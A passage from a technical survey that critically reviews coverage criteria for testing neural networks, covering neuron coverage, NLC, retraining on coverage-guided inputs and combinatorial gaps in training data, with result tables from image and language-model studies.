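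Input distribution coverage counts combinations of features that a second network has learned from the images. Kim and colleagues, who are critical of much of this field, describe its correlation with fault detection as strong. They see the measure as a complement to those taken inside the network because it captures the variety of the inputs. Its filter excludes inputs unlike the training data, which keeps a tester from raising the score with images of noise but also limits the correlation to faults that the remaining inputs can expose.

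### Raising coverage on purpose

All the test sets discussed so far were samples whose coverage happened to differ. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) deliberately raised coverage and examined how this affected the tests. Their study addresses the suspicion that aiming for higher coverage did not help programs such as DeepXplore find errors.

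They started from two standard methods of making adversarial examples, Carlini–Wagner and projected gradient descent (PGD), and added a coverage term. For Carlini–Wagner, the program looks for a change *δ* to an image *x* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

*c* · *L*(*h*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) + ‖*δ*‖ + *λ* · Σ*ₗ* div(out*ₗ*(*x* + *δ*), *U*)

*h* is the network and *y* is the correct answer. The first term is small when the network answers wrongly, and the second is small when the image has barely changed. The third is small when the activity in each layer *l* is close to *U*, an even spread over all its neurons. An even spread tends to activate neurons that would otherwise stay inactive, which raises neuron coverage. The weight *λ* sets how much the third term counts, and at *λ* = 0 the method is an ordinary attack.

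Harel-Canada and colleagues applied the method to eight networks. Four classify handwritten digits, two classify CIFAR-10 photographs and two steer a car. The researchers made 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. For the digit and photograph sets, the original images were divided equally among the classes. With the coverage term, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.2 rose by an average of 17% of its original value, and in some cases by far more.

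They then correlated neuron coverage with three qualities of the test set. The first was the share of images that the network got wrong. For the steering networks, they cut the steering angle into steps of two degrees and counted a different step as an error. The second was how natural the images looked, according to two automatic scores from research on image generators. The third was how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes, because a test set that always produces the answer "bird" exercises little of the network's behaviour. The eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds made 64 correlations for errors, and they report the other two qualities out of 64 as well:

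| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More errors found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| More natural images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| More even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The answers are skewed because some classes activate more neurons than others, and a program that raises coverage pushes images towards those classes.

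In the results that Harel-Canada and colleagues report, neuron coverage looks unrelated to errors on average, which is weaker than their conclusion that higher coverage leads to fewer defects. Averaged over the networks, the coefficients for seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold lie between −0.08 and 0.10. The exception is −0.38, at a threshold of zero, where most of the networks were already close to full coverage. Results for individual networks vary widely in both directions. The two strong positive coefficients, 0.76 and 0.75, both come from one digit network under one attack, while another digit network under the other attack gives −0.52 at the same two thresholds. The loss of naturalness is more consistent than the effect on errors.

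Comparing the same attack with and without the coverage aim is more informative. The altered images fooled the networks 65% of the time with *λ* = 0, 53% with *λ* = 1 and 35% with *λ* = 100,000. Adding the coverage aim therefore made the search worse at finding errors, as the sceptics had suspected. This doesn't show that tests with high coverage are bad in themselves, because one program had to satisfy competing demands with a small change to each image, and almost any additional demand would have left less room for causing an error. In about 23% of the test sets, every image still fooled the network.

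### NLC

Yuan, Pang and Wang thought that the idea of coverage was sound and that researchers had been measuring the wrong thing. In Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, which they presented at the ICSE software engineering conference in 2023, they argue that a single neuron is the wrong unit, because the neurons of a layer work together, and that a threshold discards most of what a neuron's output contains. Their criterion, called NLC for "neural coverage", has no threshold. It measures how widely the activations of a whole layer spread, and how they vary together:

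NLC = Σ*ₗ* (1/*mₗ*²) Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* |cov(*nᵢ*, *nⱼ*)|

For each layer, a tester computes the covariance of every pair of neurons over the test set, including each neuron paired with itself. Covariance is positive when two neurons tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, the average squared distance of its activations from their mean. The tester adds up the absolute values of the covariances in each layer, divides by the number of pairs in that layer, and sums the results over all layers.

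No one knows the true coverage of a test set, so Yuan and colleagues built test sets whose order seemed beyond dispute. One was the standard test set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They made two others from only 100 of those photographs, by adding random noise until they had 10,000 and 100,000 images. They argued that the real photographs must be the most varied, however many noisy copies the others contain. For the network ResNet-50, the test sets added this much to the coverage already reached by the training data:

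| Criterion | 10,000 photographs | 100,000 noisy copies | 10,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.2% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| k-multisection, 100 sections | 8.5% | 28.4% | 27.0% |
| Boundary coverage | 0% | 4.9% | 1.8% |

Only NLC ranks the photographs first. The other criteria give higher scores for quantity or noise. A test on BigGAN, an image-generating network, led to the same conclusion. Yuan and colleagues compared 3,200 inputs spread over all ten CIFAR-10 classes with 16,000 inputs from half of the classes. NLC was 654 for the smaller, more varied set and 281 for the larger one, while top-1 neuron coverage was higher for the larger set, at 27% compared with 17%.

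Yuan and colleagues tested whether NLC reflects errors by making adversarial examples from the training images. On ResNet-50, NLC was 1.0 for the ordinary test set, 2.4 for the Carlini–Wagner examples and 22.9 for the PGD examples. Boundary coverage also rose, from zero to as much as 13.8%. To separate the effect of the errors from that of altering the images, they altered 1,000 test images in the same way but kept only changes that left the network's answer the same. With Carlini–Wagner changes, boundary coverage was still 3.3%, although these images exposed no errors. NLC was 0.13, compared with 1.0 for the ordinary test set. They also used the criteria to guide a program that blurs, rotates and otherwise changes images, and found the highest rate of errors when the program used NLC to choose which changes to keep.

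This was the strongest case anyone had made for a neuron-based criterion, and Kim and colleagues devoted a whole paper to arguing against it. Their first objection is that adding tests can lower the score, even when none are removed. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4, or 62.5, and the score falls with it.

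Yuan and colleagues knew about this and proposed updating the score only when an input would raise it. But the final score then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, if the tests at +10 and −10 run first, the score reaches 100 and the tests at +5 and −5 don't change it. If the tests at +5 and −5 run first, they raise the score from 0 to 25, and the tests at +10 and −10 then raise it only to 62.5.

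File order makes a smaller difference on real networks. Kim and colleagues shuffled the standard test sets 20 times for each of three networks and compared the highest and lowest scores. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was 0.8% to 4.2% below the highest. On ImageNet, the gap was 7.5% to 8.7% for two of the networks and 10.42% for VGG-16. A 10% difference in score between two test sets could therefore come from file order alone.

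Kim and colleagues found other weaknesses in the formula. Because NLC adds up all the layers, a layer with large activations can dominate the score, and the last layer supplied over 89% of the total in every case they examined. Adding absolute values also loses information about which neurons vary together. For example, two layers might each have three neurons with a variance of 4. In the first layer, neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1, and so do neurons 2 and 3. In the second, neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2 and neuron 2 varies independently. The absolute values in the covariance matrix sum to 16 for both layers. Kim and colleagues suggest using the matrix's determinant instead, which is 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second. This resembles geometric diversity, which is also a determinant. They acknowledge that it would not fix the other problems.

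### Coverage, variety and fault finding

More fundamentally, Kim and colleagues reject the assumption behind the 2023 experiments that a test set should have higher coverage if it is more varied or exposes more faults. A test set made up entirely of strange corner cases can be extremely varied and still omit the ordinary cases. A single test that crashes a program finds a fault while covering very little of the code, whereas a large set of routine tests may cover nearly everything and find no faults. On this view, a criterion that gives its highest score to a set of adversarial examples is measuring something other than coverage.

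They tried to support this with counterexamples, which are less persuasive than the argument. In one, they deliberately damaged 101 copies of a network and checked which could be told apart from the original. Ordinary test images revealed a difference in 44 copies, and images with adversarial changes that left the answer the same did so in 46. This contradicts the ranking that Yuan and colleagues had assumed, but the difference is only two copies.

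In another experiment, Kim and colleagues compared the real CIFAR-10 test images with noisy copies of 100 of them, using the average pattern of activity in the network. The two patterns were very similar, even when the 100 images were picked at random, and they conclude that the copies need not be less varied. But matching the average of a larger collection suggests that a set is representative, not that it is equally varied. A hundred well-chosen photographs can have the same average as 10,000 and still show only a hundred things. Their point that a ranking by variety depends on how one measures it is more convincing, as with the three sets of ten photographs earlier.

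If coverage measures neither variety nor the ability to find faults, experimenters need another way to judge it. Kim and colleagues propose comparing test sets that grow step by step, each containing the one before it. Each larger set is then at least as strong as the last, so experimenters can see how sensitive each criterion is to the improvement. They also want tests against a wide range of faults, preferably real ones that developers encountered while building networks. No comprehensive collection of such faults exists yet, so they recommend artificial ones for now.

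Their argument also limits what the correlation studies can prove. If coverage only records what a team has tried, the record can be accurate even when coverage correlates weakly with errors, but a weak correlation removes the usual reason for caring about the coverage score.

### Language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image networks. Ren and colleagues asked the same questions about transformers, using a design that separates errors from novelty. They began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They then made two sets of 5,000 altered copies, with small changes such as misspellings and replaced words. In the first set, which Ren and colleagues call noise, the model's answer stayed the same, and in the second the changes made it wrong. In one of their examples, writing "Htow" for "How" left the answer unchanged, while writing "medicwne" for "medicine" changed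 it.

Adding the erroneous texts to the originals raised almost every coverage score, often by a lot, but adding harmless texts with noise had nearly the same effect. In the group of models that includes Llama, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with the erroneous texts and 21.6 with the harmless ones. Across all criteria and types of model, Ren and colleagues report that erroneous texts added 0.32% more coverage than noise, though the totals in their results give 0.28%. The difference was statistically significant for most criteria other than NLC, so it is probably real, but it is far too small to help a tester recognise a test set that finds errors. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 distinguished the two somewhat better in the Llama group, rising by 4.1 points with erroneous texts and 1.9 with noise.

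The criteria were much better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues used a test devised by Yuan and colleagues, comparing the original texts with sets made by slightly altering a small part of them many times. Coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 classification settings. The count in their tables rises to 44 of 55 when text-generation tasks are included. Several of the failures came from saturation, as in BERT's neuron coverage at low thresholds.

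These results nearly reverse the ones from 2023. On images, NLC was the only criterion that always ranked such sets correctly. On the text classification tasks, it succeeded with one model out of three and its repaired version with two, while boundary coverage and strong activation coverage succeeded with all three. Ren and colleagues blame NLC's sensitivity to individual samples and their order. A difference in method may also have contributed, since Yuan and colleagues counted only what a test set added to the coverage of the training data, whereas Ren and colleagues measured the coverage of each set by itself. A team could not have predicted from the image results which criterion would work on text.

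Coverage tracked the mix of categories even more reliably. Ren and colleagues compared 2,500 texts of one class, 5,000 texts of the same class, and 5,000 texts divided equally between two classes. Coverage should rise at each step, and it did in 30 of 33 settings. For example, boundary coverage for BERT rose from 39.9% to 42.0% when they doubled the number of texts, and to 49.6% when half of the texts came from a second class. This is useful, but only modestly, because anyone with labelled data can count the classes directly. It would help most with unlabelled texts, when a team has to choose which ones to label.

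Ren and colleagues also tested coverage as a guide for generating new inputs. A program altered texts at random, and whenever an altered text raised coverage, the program kept it as a starting point for further changes. They generated 10,000 texts in each way and counted those that made a model answer wrongly:

| Guidance | Texts that caused an error, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
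| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

With all three criteria, the share rose from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, which doesn't match these figures.) The guided program therefore found 29% more errors among the same number of texts. For tasks such as translation, the altered texts also lowered the models' BLEU scores, which measure how closely a text matches a reference version, by 10.65% with all three criteria and by 7.11% with random changes.

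This result is more favourable to coverage than the experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues, probably because coverage plays a different role in the search. In their experiment, coverage competed with the attack inside a single calculation. Ren and colleagues use it only to choose which texts to change again, so it can direct the search to new areas without weakening any individual attempt. However, guiding the search this way takes time. With all three criteria, the program took about 265 seconds on the classification tasks and more than two hours on the generation tasks. Ren and colleagues give no time for random changes, so it is unclear whether a tester with two hours would find more errors by measuring coverage or by trying more texts.

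## Experiments that retrain models on inputs chosen for coverage

Retraining experiments give more direct evidence about training data than correlation studies do. If a coverage criterion can identify inputs that a network can still learn from, adding those inputs to the training set should improve the network more than adding others.

### The procedure and its control

A typical retraining experiment has five steps:

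1. Train a network and measure its accuracy on ordinary and altered test images.
2. Alter some images, for example by blurring or rotating them, and give each one the label of its original.
3. Keep the altered images that the network gets wrong and that raise coverage.
4. Add them to the training set and retrain the network.
5. Measure its accuracy again, on images that played no part in the retraining.

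If accuracy improves after retraining, coverage is only one of several possible reasons. The network has also been trained on more images, including blurred or rotated ones and ones it used to get wrong. To isolate the effect of coverage, experimenters need to retrain a second network in the same way, on the same number of misclassified images chosen without regard to coverage. If accuracy on altered images rises from 60% to 80% in the first network and to 79% in the second, coverage accounts for one of the 20 points.

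The two networks must also be retrained the same way. *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs* (Durán and Felderer, 2022) compared three retraining methods on German traffic signs. Training from scratch on the old and new images gave a best accuracy of 96% to 97%, depending on how the images were ordered. Continuing from the existing weights with the same images gave 93% to 95%, and continuing with only the new images gave 89% to 90%. The last method used far fewer images, which probably explains part of the difference.

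### DeepXplore's gain

Pei and colleagues, who introduced neuron coverage, reported the first result of this kind. They added 100 images generated by DeepXplore to 60,000 handwritten digits and retrained three small networks for five passes through the data. Accuracy improved by 1–3% more on average than when they added 100 adversarial or 100 randomly selected images.

The numbers of added images were equal, so the advantage didn't come from extra data alone. But DeepXplore searches for images on which several networks disagree as well as for higher coverage, and either aim could explain the gain. Pei and colleagues ran the search with and without the coverage aim in three trials of 2,000 digits. With the coverage aim, the program found 10% to 14% fewer images, and those images differed more from their originals. The trials compared the variety of the images but didn't retrain networks on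 them.

### Whether robustness rises with coverage

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on a much larger scale in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 networks on digits or CIFAR-10 photographs and attacked each with three methods. They then retrained each network separately on the successful adversarial examples from each attack, which produced another 75 networks.

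They measured robustness with the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest change to an image that could fool the network, and the Lipschitz constant, which limits how strongly a change in the input can affect the output. They then checked whether robustness improved more when the adversarial examples had raised coverage more. They found no significant correlation for any criterion except top-k neuron coverage, which correlated negatively with the CLEVER score on the photographs.

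One possible reason, based on the attack measures, is that the images that raised coverage most were less useful for training. Adversarial examples that fooled a network by a wide margin, with the wrong answer much more probable than the next one, tended to raise multisection, boundary and strong-activation coverage more. But on the digits, wider margins were associated with smaller gains in the CLEVER score.

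This evidence is limited because Dong and colleagues took their images from attacks and did not select them for coverage. The comparisons also rest on 42 retrained digit networks and 33 photograph networks, too few to detect a correlation much weaker than about 0.2. For the photographs, they accepted an initial network with accuracy above 80% but required more than 85% after retraining, so longer or better training could account for some of the change in robustness.

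In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Shenao Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) enlarged the training sets of eight networks in ten steps. (This is a different Yan from the one who worked with Chen on the correlation study of the same year.) At each step, they added the 250 adversarial images that raised coverage most and retrained the original network on the enlarged set.

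For LeNet-1, a small digit-recognition network, none of the 11 quality measures improved steadily as coverage rose, and the other networks behaved similarly. Retraining is noisy, so an uneven rise alone would not rule out a benefit. The correlations are better evidence, and all of those between a coverage score and a quality measure were between -0.4 and 0.4. There was also little coverage left to gain, since LeNet-1's original training set already had full neuron coverage at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, and some other scores started above 98%.

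### Coverage-guided images against gradient-based ones

Yan and colleagues also compared two ways of generating the images. DeepHunter blurs, rotates and otherwise changes images, and uses coverage to guide its search. PGD, the attack described earlier, uses the network's gradients, which show how to change each pixel to make an error more likely. PGD fooled seven of the eight networks with at least 99.8% of its images. DeepHunter's success rate ranged from 61.7% to 94.4% and was higher than PGD's on only one network, VGG-16.

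They then retrained each network on coverage-guided images, and separately with PGD. These are the accuracies for three of the networks, with the starting values worked out from the changes they report:

| Network and test images | Before | After coverage-guided retraining | After PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (digits), ordinary | 98.7% | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| LeNet-1, coverage-guided | 87.9% | 90.3% | 91.3% |
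| LeNet-1, PGD | 0% | 0% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10), ordinary | 91.7% | 75.4% | 86.7% |
| ResNet-20, coverage-guided | 59.1% | 60.5% | 57.5% |
| ResNet-20, PGD | 0% | 0.1% | 36.6% |
| SADL-1 (house numbers), ordinary | 89.7% | 94.0% | 85.8% |
| SADL-1, coverage-guided | 76.1% | 83.0% | 71.3% |
| SADL-1, PGD | 0% | 0% | 46.6% |

Coverage-guided retraining raised accuracy on coverage-guided images for seven of the eight networks but hardly helped against PGD attacks. The eighth network, VGG-16, failed to learn from the coverage-guided images and ended at about 10% accuracy on everything, which is chance level for ten classes. PGD training gave much larger gains against PGD attacks, but it lowered accuracy on coverage-guided images for five networks.

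Each method therefore mainly protects against its own kind of image. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of coverage, because the methods also differ in the number of images and the kind of alteration. PGD training generates new adversarial images throughout training, while the coverage-guided method mixes previously generated images into the training set.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the study and added satellite photographs, a larger network and a second gradient-based attack. (This is Zhou Yang's team, not the one that developed NovelSum.) They confirmed three of the findings:

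- Quality does not improve steadily as coverage rises.
- Gradient-based methods expose more errors.
- Training with gradient-based methods does not fix the errors that coverage-guided images expose, and tends to make them more frequent.

Yang and colleagues did not confirm Yan and colleagues' explanation for the third finding, which attributed it to the kinds of alteration involved: DeepHunter can rotate and blur images, but PGD only changes pixel values. To test this, Yang and colleagues limited one version of DeepHunter to changes such as brightness, contrast and noise, and another to changes such as rotation and blurring. Gradient-based training protected models no better against the first version than against the second. This weakens the explanation but doesn't refute it, because brightening a whole image is still very different from PGD's calculated change to each pixel.

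The replication also found that retraining significantly lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Yang and colleagues see the same pattern in the original results, but those results differ by retraining method. PGD training lowered ordinary accuracy for all eight networks, while coverage-guided retraining raised it for five, including all three that read house numbers.

### The same search with and without coverage

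Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the control needed to answer the question. They altered images at random and kept those that the current network got wrong. In one version they added to the training set only the images that raised coverage, and in the other only those that did not. They then retrained the network and repeated the process with the next part of the training data.

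If coverage identifies useful training images, the first version should produce better networks. None of the 11 quality measures differed significantly, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the choice of images had no effect. These results don't prove that the two kinds of image are equally useful. Yang and colleagues also don't report the size of the differences or whether they added equal numbers of images.

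Pavlitskaya and colleagues asked the same question about a harder task, finding people in crowded scenes. They trained the detector YOLOv3 on 10,000 photographs and searched another 5,000 for errors, which they defined as cases where altering a photograph reduced detection performance to at most 60% of its original value, or 30% in a stricter version. For some detectors, they also required the altered photograph to have higher neuron, boundary or strong-activation coverage than the original.

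The following scores are mean average precision, which combines how many people a detector finds with how many false detections it makes. They are for detectors retrained on naturally altered photographs, calculated from the relative gains in the paper:

| Test photographs | Before | After, with the coverage condition | After, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.5% | 54.9% | 54.7% |
| Adversarial | 28.7% | 46.0% | 46.9% |
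| Corrupted (for example by noise or blur) | 25.3% | 34.6% | 35.3% |

Retraining helped a great deal, but the coverage condition made almost no difference. The two detectors retrained without it scored 45.5% and 48.4% on adversarial photographs, a larger gap than the one between the two group averages. With adversarial alterations instead of natural ones, the averages were again slightly higher without the coverage condition.

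Some of the improvement probably came from new scenes, because Pavlitskaya and colleagues also added the original of each altered photograph, and the first detector had never seen those scenes. They do not compare against plain augmentation, which adds altered photographs whether or not they cause errors. They also do not show that the numbers of added photographs were equal. The coverage condition can only reduce the number of errors a given search yields, so the detectors retrained with it may have had less to learn from.

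Durán and Felderer did compare equal numbers. They pooled ordinary and adversarial training images, ranked them in four ways and continued training on the first 5,000 traffic signs or the first 3,000 photographs of natural scenes. They tested the networks on ordinary images and an adversarial version of each:

| Ranking | Traffic signs | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 58.9% | 47.7% |
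| Neuron coverage | 40.0% | 56.0% |
| Random | 82.0% | 59.0% |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 86.0% | 59.0% |
| Distance-based surprise | 86.0% | 59.5% |

Retraining the traffic-sign network on the images ranked highest by neuron coverage made it worse. But Durán and Felderer scored each image separately, by the share of neurons it activates. The highest-ranked images may all activate the same neurons, so 5,000 of them could cover less of the network than a random selection. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this ranking than against selecting a set of images for their combined coverage.

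Selecting inputs by surprise did better, although its advantage over random selection was small and depended on the method. When Durán and Felderer retrained on adversarial traffic signs alone, random order reached 89.8% and ordering by either kind of surprise reached 89.0%.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not shown a clear advantage for neuron-level criteria. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) compares ways of choosing adversarial images for retraining. Methods that use information from inside the network, including one based on boundary coverage, improved accuracy more than methods that use only its inputs and outputs, but random selection beat all of the methods in some cases.

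Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) report the largest gain, in *FuzzInsight*. They altered images of digits, house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects with effects such as fog, rain and blur, and used seven coverage criteria to guide the search for errors. After retraining, accuracy on altered images the networks had not seen rose by an average of 77.5 percentage points. Accuracy on the original test images fell by 0.37 points on average and 2.35 at most.

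The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting accuracy. The search keeps only images that the original network gets wrong, so accuracy on the held-out images started at zero if they came from the same search. The choice of criterion had little effect on the gain but a large effect on search time. A search guided by multisection coverage took more than two days on average. A search guided by the average distance of a class's images from the centre of that class in the network's final layer took about two hours.

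For language models, the more favourable evidence comes from selecting existing data. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) reports that a coverage-based method beat random selection when the fine-tuning data came from several domains. Within a single domain, a random sample already gave good coverage. Both approaches did better than choosing the most difficult examples. *MADS* (2026) uses a language model's neuron activations to choose a varied set of instructions. In both cases, coverage or variety describes the whole selected set, which is more relevant to what training data should contain than a search for altered images that cause errors.

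A coverage score computed before retraining also applies only to the old network. Retraining changes the weights, so the same images can activate different neurons afterwards. Most of the person detectors that Pavlitskaya and colleagues retrained had lower neuron coverage than the original but detected people better. A team that used coverage as a pass mark could therefore see its score fall after improving the detector.

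All 84 search configurations that Vekariya and colleagues tested used some coverage criterion, so comparing them cannot show what coverage contributed. A safety case could cite their gain as evidence for retraining on images with fog and blur. To attribute the gain to coverage, the team would need to run the same search without coverage guidance, add the same number of misclassified images, and retrain several times each way to see whether the difference exceeds the normal variation between runs.

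## Studies that predict errors from gaps in the training data

If gaps in the training data cause errors, a model should do worse on new inputs that fall into those gaps. Researchers test this by listing the combinations of factor values in the training set, sorting new inputs into *covered* and *uncovered* groups, and comparing the model's accuracy on the two. An input is covered if the training set contains all its combinations, and uncovered otherwise. Unlike the correlation studies, this design tests a measure of training data.

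For a safety case, it matters both how much worse the model does on uncovered inputs and what share of its errors occur on them. A model can do very badly on the few inputs that fall into a gap and still make most of its errors elsewhere.

### Rotated digits

Cody and colleagues, who described handwritten digits by four factors, ran the most detailed study of this kind. They took 1,000 images of each digit and rotated all 10,000 by six different angles. A network trained on 9,000 upright images read 99% of the other 1,000 correctly. It did much worse on rotated images, especially those with a pair of factor values missing from the upright data. The last column comes from multiplying out the paper's figures:

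| Rotation | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, covered | Accuracy, uncovered | Share of errors on covered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% | 93% |
| 30° | 75% | 76% | 51% | 93% |
| 45° | 44% | 49% | 18% | 75% |
| 60° | 27% | 31% | 10% | 74% |
| 75° | 20% | 24% | 9% | 71% |
| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% | 65% |

The network was less accurate on uncovered images than on covered ones at every angle, and from 60 degrees on it did no better on uncovered images than guessing among ten digits. But its accuracy on covered images also fell sharply, to 31% at 60 degrees, although every pair of values in them had appeared in the upright data. Most errors at every angle were on covered images, so a team that trusted the network wherever the data had no gap would have accepted most of its errors.

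Two of the four factors, the digit and whether it has a closed loop, come from the correct label. A new image must therefore be labelled before anyone can tell whether it is covered, so this version of the measure can't serve as a warning during operation. For the same reason, some of the difference between the groups may come from the digits themselves. A quarter turn changes the look of a 7 much more than that of a 0, for example, and Cody and colleagues don't report results for each digit separately.

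### Which gap follows accuracy

The direction in which a team counts the gap matters a great deal here:

| Rotation | Upright pairs missing from rotated data | Rotated pairs missing from upright data | Rotated images that are uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 4% | 7% | 1.6% |
| 30° | 6% | 5% | 3.8% |
| 45° | 9% | 10% | 16.8% |
| 60° | 15% | 7% | 21.3% |
| 75° | 25% | 7% | about 25% |
| 90° | 28% | 9% | 31.5% |

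Cody and colleagues base their claim of a correlation on the share of pairs in the upright data that are missing from the rotated data. This share rises at every step as accuracy falls, but it counts pairs that no longer appear in the network's input. The score needed for a safety case is the reverse, the share of pairs in the rotated data that are missing from the upright data, and it barely follows accuracy. It was 7% both at 15 degrees, where the network classified 95% of images correctly, and at 75 degrees, where it classified 20% correctly.

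This score probably does badly because it gives every pair the same weight, whether the pair appears in one image or a thousand. The share of uncovered images, which reflects how many images contain each pair, rises at every angle. Cody and colleagues report the numbers of uncovered images but don't turn them into a score, and a team might do better with this share than with the published formula. But six angles of one dataset are limited evidence, and at 30 degrees only 3.8% of images were uncovered although accuracy had already fallen to 75%.

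The correlation between coverage and error also depends on a single factor, the image's region on the learned map. Cody and colleagues had added this factor because it responds to rotation, and they found no correlation without it. A team that doesn't know what will change once the system is in use can't choose its factors this way, although a learned map might pick up some changes that nobody foresaw.

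The map alone is not enough to identify hard images either. In a looser version of the test, Cody and colleagues counted an image as uncovered if its region of the map contained any uncovered image. The difference at 45 degrees shrank to 55% against 39%, and at 90 degrees the covered images did slightly worse than the uncovered ones. Much of the original test's ability to identify hard images evidently came from combining the map with the other factors, which favours counting pairs.

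### Choosing training images by their gaps

Cody and colleagues also compared networks trained on two sets of digits. One set had 9,000 digits rotated by 15 degrees, and the other had 4,000 at each of 0, 15 and 30 degrees. They tested both networks on 10,000 images at each of 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The broader set left 232 of the 30,000 test images uncovered, compared with 1,337 for the narrower one. The network trained on the broader set classified about 85% of the test images correctly, compared with 73% for the other network.

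Coverage is only one possible reason for the gain. The broader set was also a third larger and included one of the test angles. Since the study had only 10,000 images at each angle, the test apparently included the 4,000 images at 30 degrees that the broader network had trained on. The broader network gave about 3,500 more correct answers, but the number of uncovered images fell by only 1,105. Even if all 1,105 had changed from wrong to right, they would make up less than a third of the gain. Training on several angles clearly helped, but mostly on images that the score already counted as covered.

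In a third experiment, Cody and colleagues tested which new images a team should label when a model moves to new conditions. They continued training the upright network on digits rotated by 60, 75 or 90 degrees. Training only on uncovered images brought no improvement. Mixing 50 or 100 of them into a random sample gave lower accuracy than the random sample alone, even though the network had more images to learn from. Cody and colleagues suggest that the uncovered images are edge cases, and that fitting the network to these scattered points damages its performance on other images.

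Under the looser definition, based on regions of the map, the additional images did help. But they were added to the random sample, so the benefit may come just from having more images. A team that collects only images that fill its identified gaps could get a worse model than one that samples at random, at least as measured by average accuracy.

### Whether the digits refute Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues reported that neuron-level coverage did not correlate with the number of ordinary inputs a network gets wrong. Cody and colleagues write that their results "clearly falsify" those experiments. That claim is too strong, because Li and colleagues measured coverage inside a network, while Cody and colleagues measured it on the data.

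The sets of digits also differ in difficulty because the researchers rotated them, so anything that grows with the angle would correlate with error. A coverage criterion is supposed to give higher scores to tests that find more errors, but here the test sets that covered less of the training data's combinations produced more errors. The digit results do suggest that missing combinations of named factors can identify harder images, a possibility that Li and colleagues' experiments did not address.

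### Six small datasets

Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, looked for a link between gaps and errors in six public datasets, including ones on wine, rice and breast cancer. They trained three kinds of simple classifier on 80% of each dataset and sorted the remaining items into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. For each group, they measured the share of combinations in the training data that were missing from the group. They treated a large difference between the groups as a sign that coverage can anticipate errors.

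They also tried *metric learning*, which describes the items by new features that move different classes farther apart. This increased the difference in 10 of 18 cases, left it about the same in five and reduced it in three, all with the rice data. The count is biased towards metric learning, because they picked the best of three methods for each case and the methods had learned from all the data, including the labels of the test items.

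The difference between the groups may largely result from their unequal sizes. A classifier that is right 90% of the time has nine times as many correct answers as errors, and the smaller group will lack more of the training combinations even if the errors fall completely at random. This would explain why the difference grew with the classifier's accuracy, and why it was close to zero in the one case where the groups were almost equal in size, a classifier for the yeast data that was right 48% of the time. Comparing the errors with an equally large random sample of correct answers would show whether group size explains the difference.

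### Aircraft in satellite images

An earlier example from Virginia Tech and NIST counts the gap in the direction that a safety case needs. Lanus and colleagues used it in 2021 to illustrate set-difference coverage, and Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *ATTL*, give the figures. The data are 32,000 small satellite images from California, a quarter of which show an aircraft. The researchers described each image by the mean and variance of six measures of colour and brightness, with three bands for each, and counted the pairs that link one of these to the label:

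| Trained on | Tested on | Pairs in the test data missing from training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California (21,151 images) | Northern California (10,849) | 8 of 67 (12%) | Accuracy fell from 98% to 92.2% |
| Northern California | Southern California | 1 of 60 (2%) | No drop |

The model trained on half as many images transferred better. Kuhn and colleagues write that the coverage measure could have predicted this surprising result. They may be right, but this is only one pair of datasets, and a random guess about which model would transfer better had an even chance of being correct. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) were more cautious in their draft white paper, *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*. They introduced such measures as research tools and left later work to determine which are useful for assurance.

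The missing pairs can't explain most of the errors, either. Ahamed and colleagues report that fewer than 100 northern images contained a missing pair, but the southern model's accuracy of 92.2% means it got about 850 northern images wrong. At least 88% of its errors were therefore on images with no missing pair. The gap score correctly predicted which direction of transfer would work better, but not which images the model would get wrong.

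Ahamed and colleagues then looked at combinations of three to five values. They added every northern image with a missing combination to the southern training set, and compared this with adding the same number of random northern images. These are average accuracies over three training runs:

| Northern images added | Chosen for gaps | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| 240 | 95.1% | 94.4% |
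| 395 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| 758 | 96.5% | 95.4% |
| 879 | 97.1% | 96.2% |

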